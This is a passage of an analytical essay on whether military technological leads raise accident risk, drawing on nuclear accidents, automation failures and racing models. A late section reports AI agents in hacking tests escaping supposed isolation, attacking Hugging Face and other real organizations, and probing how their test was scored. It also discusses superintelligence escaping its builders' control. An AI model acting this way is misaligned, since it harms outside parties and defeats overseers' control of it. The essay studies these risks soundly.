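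Sabotage can turn a system against its owner. Breaking Defense mentions "data poisoning", in which someone feeds a machine-learning system misleading examples so that it learns the wrong thing. Deterrence can help somewhat because a saboteur acts on purpose, but it works badly against someone who expects to remain anonymous, and well-made sabotage looks like an ordinary malfunction.

Complex systems don't always fail. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, notes that the systems that control nuclear weapons produced a few false alarms in 50 years, but none led to a loss. She mostly credits their very conservative engineering. This gives us reason to doubt that every advance must increase the loss of control, but also to worry about a race for superiority, because conservative engineers avoid technology that nobody can yet show to be safe, while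 a military that wants a lead seeks it out.

Danzig's claim about other countries is weaker than the rest. Some technologies have taken decades to spread, and he says only that safety standards abroad are likely to be lower. The leader also runs into a new technology's surprises first, as the United States did in the accident at Bikini. A country that adopts a weapon ten years later may be able to avoid some of the leader's mistakes if it hears about them.

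### Adding up the risks

The imaginary state's yearly risks of attack and accident again add up to 3 percent. A technological lead halves its risk of attack, and the table shows two possibilities for its accident risks. All the figures are invented.

| Yearly risk | Without a lead | With a lead, if accident risks rise a lot | With a lead, if accident risks rise a little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 2% | 1% | 1% |
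| Own accidents | 0.5% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Others' accidents | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| **Total** | **3%** | **3.5%** | **2.3%** |

Danzig's four steps are true in both versions, since the lead increases both accident risks, but the state becomes less safe in only one. Without the lead, its chance of suffering at least one grave harm over 20 years is about 46 percent. With the lead, that chance rises to about 51 percent if the accident risks rise a lot, and falls to about 37 percent if they rise a little. The lead makes the state less safe once it adds more than one percentage point to the two accident risks together.

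Danzig says that nobody can reliably estimate such risks, and simple statistics support his claim. If a weapon has gone ten years without a grave accident, we can be 95 percent confident only that its yearly risk is below about 26 percent. To be equally confident that the risk is below 1 percent, we would need about 300 years without such an accident. Engineers can improve these estimates by studying near misses and the failure rates of parts, but those methods don't help much with a new system or with how it might interact with a rival's.

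So Danzig claims to know that one part of the total risk will rise, but not by how much. That is coherent, since someone who starts driving twice as far can expect a higher risk of a crash without knowing what the risk is. But the claim isn't enough to settle whether a technological lead makes a state safer overall.

The comparison also depends on what rivals would have done without a leader to copy. In the worse version, the risk from others' accidents triples to 1.5 percent because they copy the leader's weapons. If they would have built the same weapons anyway, that risk would be 1.5 percent with or without a lead. The lead would then lower the total risk from 4 percent to 3.5 percent.

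Grave harms also differ in severity. If an attack would kill ten million people and an accident 100,000, halving the risk of attack in the example would save 100,000 lives a year on average. Even in the worse version, the extra accidents would kill only 1,500 people a year on average. On those assumptions, a government would be foolish to give up its lead for fear of accidents.

That changes if an accident could be as destructive as a war. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Danzig's argument to artificial superintelligence and calls its development an extreme case of "technology roulette" unless experts agree that it will be well controlled. The usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is that it could overpower any military, but such a system would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. A more decisive advantage would therefore make an accident worse.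 *The Manhattan Trap* takes no position on how likely such a loss of control is, so it too omits the most important number.

### Would a human in the loop prevent accidents?

Officials often respond to worries about automated weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve a machine's action before it happens. Danzig thinks this has "little and declining benefit". The person usually knows only what the machine reports, and often has no time to find out more.

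Pilots and missile crews today rarely see what they are shooting at. They see symbols on a screen that a computer produces by combining data from radar, infrared sensors and satellites. A Breaking Defense article describes a scenario in which an AI system blames Russia for a North Korean cyberattack on the American power grid. A person would still decide whether to retaliate, but would be misinformed about who attacked.

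A human check is most useful when it is independent. Suppose a computer mistakes ten friendly aircraft for enemies during a war. A lookout who can see the aircraft might catch nine of these mistakes, while an operator who sees only the computer's label might catch one, even though both arrangements have a human in the loop.

In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Danzig said that people already exaggerate their own part in such decisions. His example was a president who learns of an incoming nuclear attack and has perhaps 30 minutes to respond. The only evidence of the missiles comes from satellites, whose detection methods the president probably doesn't understand, and from computer models that interpret the signals. By the time the president has only a few minutes left to choose, the machines may have largely shaped the choice. Danzig conceded that the president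 could still ask whether it makes sense for anyone to be attacking at that moment.

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq involved Patriot, an American missile-defense system that can fire automatically because incoming missiles leave its crew little time to react. In March, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a hostile missile. The jet's identification signal was probably not working, and the crew had little other information to check the computer against. They did not stop the system in time, and both airmen aboard the jet died. The Army then ordered its Patriot crews to stop using automatic mode. In April, one unit misunderstood an order and unintentionally switched automatic mode back on, and a Patriot killed a US Navy pilot.

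John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In a paper for CNAS (2017), he describes how hard it is to prepare people for the small role automation leaves them. They may watch a screen for days while nothing happens, and then have seconds to notice that the computer is wrong. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes his conclusion that a badly trained crew makes Patriot "a de facto fully automated system".

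Hawley's conclusion only partly supports Danzig. If bad training was the problem, better training might make the human more useful, and Danzig's "little benefit" would reflect how militaries have treated their operators more than what operators can do. But training takes time and money, and a military in a hurry to field a new system may not spend enough of either.

Air France Flight 447 shows that people can fail even when they have more time. On June 1, 2009, the plane was flying on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed sensors iced up. The autopilot could not fly without them, so it switched off. The captain was about to take a nap, the senior co-pilot had just woken from one, and the junior co-pilot was at the controls, according to Breaking Defense. The junior co-pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost their lift. The plane hit the Atlantic a little over four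 minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

The sensors were working again within about a minute, but the stall warning made the situation harder to understand. It went silent when the plane was flying so slowly that the computer rejected its own readings, and it came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. *The Autopilot Problem* (Draeger, 2023) emphasizes that the crash had no single cause and that the interaction between crew and automation was central.

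The crash is good evidence that people who rarely fly by hand may do it badly in an emergency. But it does little to support removing human control, because the computer had already stopped flying the plane, leaving only the pilots to do it.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe a more general problem called automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other information contradicts it. A person with this bias may approve whatever the machine recommends. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that automation bias and short deadlines turn supervision of autonomous weapons into rubber-stamping. This argument concerns a human "on the loop", who can interrupt a machine but doesn't have to approve each action, and who therefore has even less reason to pay attention.

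The best-known counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning center in September 1983. His computers reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction* recounts that he believed most of his colleagues would have begun a war. They were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, while he had a civilian education.

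Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had several minutes to decide and some knowledge, independent of the satellites, of how a nuclear war would probably begin. A human in the loop is most useful in conditions like these, which are fairly common in decisions about starting a war but rare when a missile or a piece of malware is seconds from its target. Even then, human judgment is a weak safeguard if the outcome depends on which officer is on duty.

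Some people draw the opposite lesson from the shortage of time. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that the human is the limitation in decisions where attackers move faster than people can respond. Robert Work had the same worry about rivals that let machines decide. Danzig's view that the human adds little safety is compatible with this, but he concludes that designers must build safety into the machine from the start. Removing the human would save time but wouldn't make the machine more reliable.

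### Do accidents cause wars?

The American economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling had already answered part of Danzig's 2018 argument in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), where he wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen can start a war only if someone mistakes it for a missile and chooses to fire, and deterrence can influence that choice.

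Schelling thought it was harder to deter a state from starting a war after an accident than in ordinary times. Normally a state compares starting a war with staying at peace. After a false alarm, it must also consider that the other side may be about to attack, and that striking first might be the lesser disaster.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state loses nothing in peace, 60 units in a war it starts, and 100 in a war its rival starts. If it thinks its rival is about to attack with probability *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first looks better once *p* is above 60 percent. Now suppose the rival puts its missiles on submarines, where no first strike can destroy them. Starting the war would then be almost as bad for the state as being attacked, with a loss of perhaps 95. It would have to be more than 95 percent sure of an attack before striking first looked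 better, so a single false alarm would be much less likely to push it into war.

Suppose the rival instead builds accurate missiles that make its first strike more devastating, raising the state's loss from being attacked to 150. The state's loss from a war it starts is still 60, so the threshold falls to 40 percent. Schelling warned that much of what makes attacking look dangerous to an enemy also makes waiting look dangerous. His argument supports a lead in weapons that can survive an attack, such as quiet submarines, and counts against a lead in weapons that could disarm a rival.

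He was also wary of relying on speed. A state that can launch its missiles within fifteen minutes of a warning may deter its enemy, but every warning forces it to choose between starting a war by mistake and losing the means to retaliate. Missiles that can survive an attack remove this dilemma, as Wohlstetter also later argued, and an enemy who knows that the state can wait has less reason to rush its own decision.

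This led Schelling to distinguish between forces prone to accidents and forces prone to accidental war. He wrote that keeping some bombers in the air at all times might cause more crashes but also make war less likely, because the United States would not need to react instantly to a warning.

A crash can still be catastrophic even if it doesn't start a war. In January 1961, the month after *Air Force Magazine* reprinted Schelling's article, an American bomber on such a flight broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs. Neither detonated. If one had, the United States would have suffered a catastrophe however calmly both governments behaved afterwards. The same is true of an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory. Schelling was trying to prevent nuclear war, so he had little reason to discuss the harm an accident does by itself, but that harm is a large part of what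 worries Danzig.

Schelling also assumed that a person decides. Nobody in the second Patriot unit meant to turn on automatic fire. If two sides let their software choose targets or answer cyberattacks, a malfunction on one side could set off a response from the other before anyone in either government knew about it. Deterrence could still influence the officials who decide beforehand how much to automate and those who later decide whether to continue the fight, but it could not influence the automated exchange in between, because no person would be making the decisions.

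Even when people do decide, they may not know what they are responding to. Danzig said in the ChinaTalk interview that if an AI system carries out a cyberattack, the victim may be unable to tell whether someone ordered the attack, the system malfunctioned, or it escaped like a virus from a laboratory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites AI policy expert Chris Meserole's view that an accident with military AI would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate if the other side mistook it for aggression. Schelling thought a government could calm its enemy by quickly explaining that an accident had happened. But an aggressor would offer the same explanation, and outsiders have less to inspect with software than with a crashed bomber.

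### Threats that rely on losing control

Deterrence can also increase the danger of accidents. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, also published in 1960, Schelling described the idea behind brinkmanship as "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state that could not convincingly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose can still put its forces on alert or send ships to confront enemy ships, and the enemy may back down for fear that events will get out of control.

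During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Neither President Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a nuclear war, but the pressure on Khrushchev came partly from the possibility of an incident like this one.

Such a threat can still be worthwhile. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of attacking in a crisis, and an alert would cut this to 2 percent but add a 3 percent chance that someone loses control. The total risk of war falls from 10 percent to 5. But most of the remaining risk is accidental, and a state that made its forces perfectly safe would also make the threat less frightening. Schelling calls for forces under careful control in his article, and explains in his book how a loss of control can be useful. He would probably have said that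 a state needs control to decide how much risk to run. That is difficult with an opaque system, because the state doesn't know how much risk it is running.

### Has Danzig changed his mind?

Seven years after *Technology Roulette*, Danzig was urging the American government to adopt AI faster. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, Danzig (2025) warns that officials urgently need to prepare for AI's effects on cybersecurity. He told ChinaTalk that the Defense Department was already well aware of AI but needed to act.

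AI automates the search for software flaws, which helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them. Danzig therefore sees a "significant but perishable" advantage for whoever moves first. If an American model can find the flaws in a power company's software three months before any rival's model can, the company has three months to repair them. If it does nothing, the flaws will still be there for the rival's model to find, and the American lead will have been wasted.

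This is more consistent with the 2018 report than it might seem. In both works, Danzig expects rivals to follow quickly, and a slow bureaucracy would waste a short lead. He now adds that even a short lead can be critical if whoever holds it knows how to use it, and that AI systems might extend the lead by improving themselves, though he finds that possibility hard to assess. He had also worried for years about the weakness of computer systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology* describes his 2014 CNAS report as warning that digital systems give their users unprecedented powers but also "make users less secure". Repairing those systems sooner would reduce the danger of sabotage without threatening anyone.

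Later work supports his sense of urgency. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what cyberattacks could achieve, and that AI will ease that shortage. Galvin (2026) reports in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* that the US National Academies called in June 2026 for stronger security practices and a faster response to threats.

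The two positions are harder to reconcile on the adoption of AI. Danzig (2018) wrote that loss of control is exceedingly costly, and perhaps impossible, to deal with after becoming dependent on a technology, and that designers should deal with it beforehand. An agency that rushes to adopt AI may become dependent on it before anyone has done that work. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, treats resilience and risk management as part of competing in AI, so speed and safety need not always conflict, though they often compete for the same engineers' time.

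Danzig's case for moving first also includes offense. He told ChinaTalk that a state that moves early could embed exploits in an opponent's software and so deter it from attacking. But an exploit in a rival's power grid could go off by mistake, or the rival might discover it and conclude that an attack was coming. Danzig warned in 2018 about deterrents of this kind, which may discourage a deliberate attack but create a new way for an accident to begin.

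## How often have advanced military systems gone wrong?

Past accidents are the main evidence for judging Danzig's warning about future ones. The longest record concerns nuclear weapons. In 1981 the US Department of Defense listed 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons since 1950. It counted any unexpected event in which a weapon burned, exploded, leaked radioactive material, went missing or endangered the public. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the list with critical comments.

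In March 1958, a bomber accidentally dropped a nuclear bomb into Walter Gregg's garden in South Carolina. Nuclear bombs contain conventional explosives that compress the nuclear material, and these went off, wrecking the house and slightly injuring Gregg and five relatives. A nuclear explosion was impossible because the nuclear material was not in the bomb. The Air Force then ordered crews to lock their bombs in place, which made accidental drops less likely but increased the danger if the plane crashed.

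Most early bombs had a separate capsule of nuclear material, which the crew inserted only when they needed it. In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" bombs, which had the material built in. Bombers could carry them on constant alert, but an accident could now cause a nuclear explosion.

### Is the Pentagon's list complete?

The Pentagon said that, to the best of its knowledge, its list of 32 nuclear weapons accidents was complete. Eric Schlosser, a journalist who wrote *Command and Control*, a history of nuclear accidents, thinks the list is arbitrary. *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023) reports his view that 16 of the accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, and that the list omits others that could have. In January 1961, at an American air base in England, a fighter's fuel tanks fell onto the runway and caught fire beneath a hydrogen bomb.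 Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's conventional explosives detonated. The American and British governments both denied that the accident had happened, and it isn't on the list.

Schlosser also obtained a declassified Pentagon document that describes about 1,000 accidents and incidents between 1957 and 1967 alone. Two of the leading safety engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' arming and safety devices, had never seen it. The document shows that 32 is too low a count of dangerous events, but not by how much, because some of the incidents were trivial. Schlosser guesses that there were hundreds of serious incidents, if not thousands.

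Outsiders know much less about other countries. Because the Soviet Union had so many industrial accidents, Schlosser expects that it had many nuclear ones too, which is reasonable but indirect evidence. India could not hide its accident in March 2022, when it mistakenly fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan (National Security Archive, 2022). The missile carried no warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

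### Why didn't the Goldsboro bombs explode?

In August 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion with a sealed-pit bomb "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Less than two and a half years later, a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two of these bombs near Goldsboro. Each could explode with the force of about 4 million tons of TNT, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

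The first bomb went through almost the whole sequence of a real attack. As the plane twisted apart, it pulled out pins that the crew would normally have removed from the cockpit. This started a generator that powered the bomb. Pressure switches responded to the fall, a parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, another switch sent the signal to fire. The signal went no further because the crew had left the arming switch on "safe".

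Parker Jones, a safety expert at Sandia, later wrote that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). But most of them had worked as designed, keeping the bomb from arming until it fell from a plane. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes an internal Sandia film in which engineers make this point and add that the same type of switch had moved by accident in some 30 other incidents.

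The second bomb's parachute did not open, so the timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned the bomb's arming switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's electrical contacts. This bomb was not close to exploding, but the National Security Archive points out that the crash had moved the same kind of switch that had kept the first bomb from exploding.

Suppose each of four safety devices fails in one accident out of 100. If the failures are independent, all four fail in one accident out of 100 million. But if a single crash can defeat three at once, the chance could be as high as one in 100. In *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), Elise Rowan lists such hidden connections among the main reasons that official estimates of nuclear risk may be too low.

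### Castle Bravo

The bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954, Castle Bravo, exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, when its designers had expected 5 or 6 million. No part of the bomb failed, so better switches would not have helped. The designers had underestimated how much the fuel would add to the explosion, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they had wrongly treated the more common one as nearly inert.

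This is the kind of accident that Danzig's argument most clearly predicts, since it came from using something new before anyone fully understood it. The test exposed the error, as tests are meant to, but it also harmed the people living downwind.

### A false warning of attack

Early on November 9, 1979, the computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a large Soviet attack on the United States. According to *False Alarm*, a memorandum to President Carter, the system automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

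The armed forces reacted at once. American nuclear missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

At around three in the morning, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and told him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes this account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became Secretary of Defense. In a second call, the aide raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone Carter when a third call came. UPI (2019) reports that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

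Someone had loaded a training exercise into a computer that was in operational use. Accounts differ on whether it was a technician or a lieutenant colonel, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says the apparent cause was routine testing of an overworked system. *Machine Failing* adds two coincidences. A circuit at a ground station failed briefly just as the training data went in. The last genuine block of messages was also numbered 001 and the first block of training data 002, so the training data seemed to continue the genuine messages.

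Evidence from satellites and radars that did not depend on the faulty computer ended the alarm. NORAD then made sure that training tapes could not run on its main system. Seven months later, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning of a Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained that such false alerts were not rare and that officials had become complacent about them.

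GAO's 1981 audit, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, blames the problems on poor management and the attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. The Air Force had begun upgrading the computers in 1968 and still hadn't finished. Danzig worries about states that adopt technology before they understand it, but NORAD's computers were dangerous partly because they were out of date.

### Does the lack of a nuclear explosion prove the weapons were safe?

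No accident has caused a nuclear explosion in the United States or, as far as anyone knows, anywhere else. American bombs have been through fires, plane crashes and long falls. In December 1964, airmen repairing the security system of a missile silo in South Dakota set off a small rocket by removing and reinserting a fuse. The warhead, about 80 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, fell 75 feet to the bottom of the silo and did not explode. Schlosser largely credits the designers and military discipline for this record, though he also thinks luck played a part.

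The record is less reassuring statistically. If 16 accidents on the Pentagon's list could have led to a nuclear explosion and none did, we can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of an explosion in each was below about 17 percent. Counting all 1,000 incidents in Schlosser's document lowers that limit to about 0.3 percent, but mostly by adding minor incidents, which doesn't make the serious accidents any less dangerous.

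After the accidents of the 1960s, American safety experts set a standard that the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, across the whole arsenal, should be no more than one in a million. In the mid-1970s, Sandia found that it could not tell how unsafe the existing weapons were in a fire or a crash. Senior officials decided that further study was enough, because no accidental explosion had happened yet. Sandia's engineers, who thought four types of weapon needed urgent attention, found this disturbing. They were right that the lack of an explosion was weak evidence that the arsenal met the one-in-a-million standard.

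Schlosser makes the opposite mistake when he argues that an accidental explosion is bound to happen because the risk is greater than zero. If the risk keeps falling, an explosion may never happen. For example, if the risk were 1 percent this year and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed 2 percent, however long the weapons existed. Schlosser himself thinks today's weapons are far safer than the old ones.

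One reason is that the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. In January 1966, a bomber collided with a tanker plane over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The United States shipped away about 1,400 tons of soil and plants. Another bomber crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland, in January 1968. The Pentagon ended the flights that year, partly because of these accidents and the cost. It also had less need for the bombers because newer missiles could survive a Soviet attack.

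### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents no matter how well people run them. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that operators don't expect and can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Workers on a tightly coupled assembly line can usually see what has gone wrong, and most problems in a complex organization like a university can wait. Perrow's examples of systems with both properties included nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons.

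Perrow called accidents in such a system "normal" because they are inherent in it, not because they are frequent. He thought no way of organizing people could eliminate them, because tight coupling calls for strict central rules, which leave no need for debate when time is short, while complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise. Adding safety devices doesn't solve the problem either, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

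Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers in California studied organizations that did dangerous work with few accidents. On an American aircraft carrier, for example, jets land within a minute or so of each other on a short, moving deck, and even the most junior sailor can halt a landing that looks unsafe. The researchers found that such "high-reliability organizations" train constantly, learn from small failures and defer to whoever knows most about a problem, whatever their rank. Authority stays at the top in routine work and moves to the people on the spot in an emergency, which would solve Perrow's dilemma if it works.

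A long period without a disaster can't show which theory is right, because the organization may be good at preventing disasters or may only have been lucky so far. The political scientist Scott Sagan therefore looked for near misses in American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose them because they should have favored high-reliability theory. They had money, discipline and strong reasons to fear an accident, and they had never caused an accidental war.

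Scott Sagan studied the safety of US nuclear weapons and found many more near misses than he had expected. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for pilots to take off in fighters with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

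A few days later, a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape of a missile launch when a satellite came over the horizon. Training data was again mistaken for a real attack in the NORAD alarm seventeen years later, so the military had probably not learned well from the first failure.

Sagan uses the Thule crash as an example of a safeguard that could have caused a disaster. The bomber that crashed had been circling over the base to monitor its early-warning radar, so that if the base went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. But if the bomber had hit the base and one of its bombs had exploded, American commanders would have lost contact with both at once, much as they would have in a Soviet attack.

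Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the evidence better. He also found that officers often hid or played down mistakes to protect their careers and their units, which made the mistakes harder to learn from. Sandia's later history fits this. When Sandia warned in 1974 that seven types of weapon had safety problems, defense officials mostly delayed. One official and his colleagues were so angry at a display of burned weapon parts that, according to a Sandia engineer, their comments "defied reason".

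Defenders of high-reliability theory can answer that someone or something kept each of these near misses from becoming an accident. La Porte replied to Sagan that his own group had described how some organizations achieve very good records and had never claimed that any could prevent every accident. That makes the theories easier to reconcile, but it leaves open whether a very good record is good enough for nuclear weapons.

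### Did the designers ask the users?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories start too late. They cover what happens after an armed force begins using a system, but designers make most of the decisions that affect safety before then. One study of military aviation mishaps estimated that 70 to 90 percent of these decisions come in the first stage of design.

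American military software has typically gone through a waterfall process. The contractor writes down the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system. Sailors and soldiers try it near the end, when fixing a basic flaw is slow and expensive. In an iterative process, by contrast, users try early versions and the designers keep changing them.

Ding reconstructed three accidents and one success from declassified documents, online discussions among engineers, and interviews with people who had built or tested the systems. For each case, he worked out what evidence to expect if each theory were true, then looked for it. He found some support for all three theories in the accidents.

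| Accident | Complexity and tight coupling | Crew and organization | Software design |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes* shoots down an Iranian airliner, 1988 | The computer may have given the airliner's track number to another plane | Operators had little experience with the system under stress | The display did not show whether a plane was climbing or descending |
| Patriot missiles hit friendly aircraft, 2003 | Radars close together produced false missile tracks | Inexperienced crews relied on the computer | Designers had not fixed identification problems seen in training |
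| USS *John S. McCain* hits a tanker, 2017 | Different stations could control different propellers | The crew was exhausted and poorly trained | Touch screens replaced throttles without advice from the Navy's own experts |

Ding's best evidence is that the *Vincennes* lacked an indicator showing whether a plane was climbing or descending. The ship's radar system, Aegis, correctly recorded that an airliner was climbing, as it would after takeoff. The crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might, and the ship fired, killing all 290 people on board. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had pressed for such an indicator in the 1970s. RCA left it out, so operators had to compare altitudes in their heads during combat. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting lasting a few hours.

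The Navy's report on the shootdown mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. If official investigators mostly examine crews, they will mostly blame crews, and counts of causes based on their reports will be misleading.

Another of Ding's examples fits neither of the older theories. In February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The battery's clock had a rounding error that grew while the computer ran. After about 100 hours, the clock was off by a third of a second, in which time a Scud travels more than 500 meters. The engineers knew about the flaw and had written a fix, but they hadn't hurried to send it because they didn't expect soldiers to leave the computer on for so long. The fault was not mysterious, and better training alone would probably not have revealed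 it to the crew.

Ding's example of success is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The Air Force planned more than 2,600 flights with software that Kessel Run, its own programming unit, had developed with constant advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the programmers fixed it within 12 hours. This was only one mission, though, and planning flights is very different from deciding in a minute whether to fire a missile. Ding doubts that constant changes would suit the software that controls nuclear weapons.

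The number of cases is weak evidence that the waterfall process makes military software less safe. If 90 percent of military software came from that process, there would be a 73 percent chance that three randomly chosen accidents all involved it, even if it had no effect on safety. Ding's stronger evidence is that people had often pointed out the flaws before anyone died. If he is right, many accidents that seem inherent to advanced technology were avoidable.

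### What do we know about AI?

The clearest recent examples of AI systems acting outside their owners' control come from civilian companies. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

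This looks like what Danzig calls an emergent effect, since much of it arose from agents working together when they were supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, the attack took place on July 11–13 and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI didn't find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. A government that doesn't yet know it caused an accident can't reassure a rival by quickly explaining it.

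The problem extended beyond one company and one model. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency.

These incidents involved civilian systems in hacking tests, so they are poor evidence of how often military systems would fail. A military system might have tighter limits on what it can do, but it would also face an enemy trying to confuse it. The incidents show that two leading developers could not reliably tell what their systems were doing, even though they had strong commercial reasons to avoid harming outsiders.

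Armed forces have less reason than companies to publish their failures, but some failures become public. In August 2025 Reuters described two accidents in US Navy tests of drone boats off California. In one, a boat stalled, and another hit it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. In the other, a few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed the problems to both software and human error, as Ding might have expected.

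Even a complete list of accidents would not give an accident rate, because that also requires knowing how much people used the systems. The Patriot's record in 2003, for example, looks dangerous when measured per engagement but fairly safe when measured per hour of use. According to *Machine Failing*, three of its 12 engagements were friendly-fire incidents, a rate of one in four. But Patriot batteries spent most of the war monitoring the sky without firing. If 40 batteries had each operated around the clock for 30 days, there would have been one such incident for every 9,600 hours of use.

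Outsiders lack reliable figures on how many hours most military systems operate, and militaries keep an unknown share of accidents secret, so it is hard to tell whether drone boats are more dangerous than crewed ships. Two collisions in the summer of 2017, including the *McCain*'s, killed 17 American sailors, but the Navy's crewed ships spend far more time at sea than its drone boats.

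## Does racing make accidents more likely?

Testing a new weapon takes time, and a rival can use that time to catch up. A state that skips the tests gets all the benefit of having the weapon early, while other countries suffer part of the harm if it goes wrong. So a state in a race has less reason to be careful than a state without rivals.

Suppose three more months of testing would cut the chance of a grave accident from 5 percent to 2 percent. The accident would do 1,000 units of harm, 400 of them to the weapon's owner. On average, testing would prevent 30 units of harm, but only 12 of those would fall on the owner. If the delay would do the owner 20 units of harm by letting its rival get ahead, the owner will skip the tests. The rival faces the same choice. If both skip the tests, neither gets ahead, and each faces a higher risk from both weapons.

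States have accepted many accidents for the sake of speed. During the Second World War, when the American military was rapidly replacing biplanes with far faster aircraft, flying accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) cites this figure from Danzig's report. Haste was only part of the reason, since huge numbers of people were learning to fly. A slower, safer build-up might also have led to more deaths by prolonging the war.

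### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

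A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much each team minds the other winning. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The follower can still win by taking fewer precautions, but it has to set its safety just below *s* − *D*, where *s* is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile if:

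s − D > s(1 − e)

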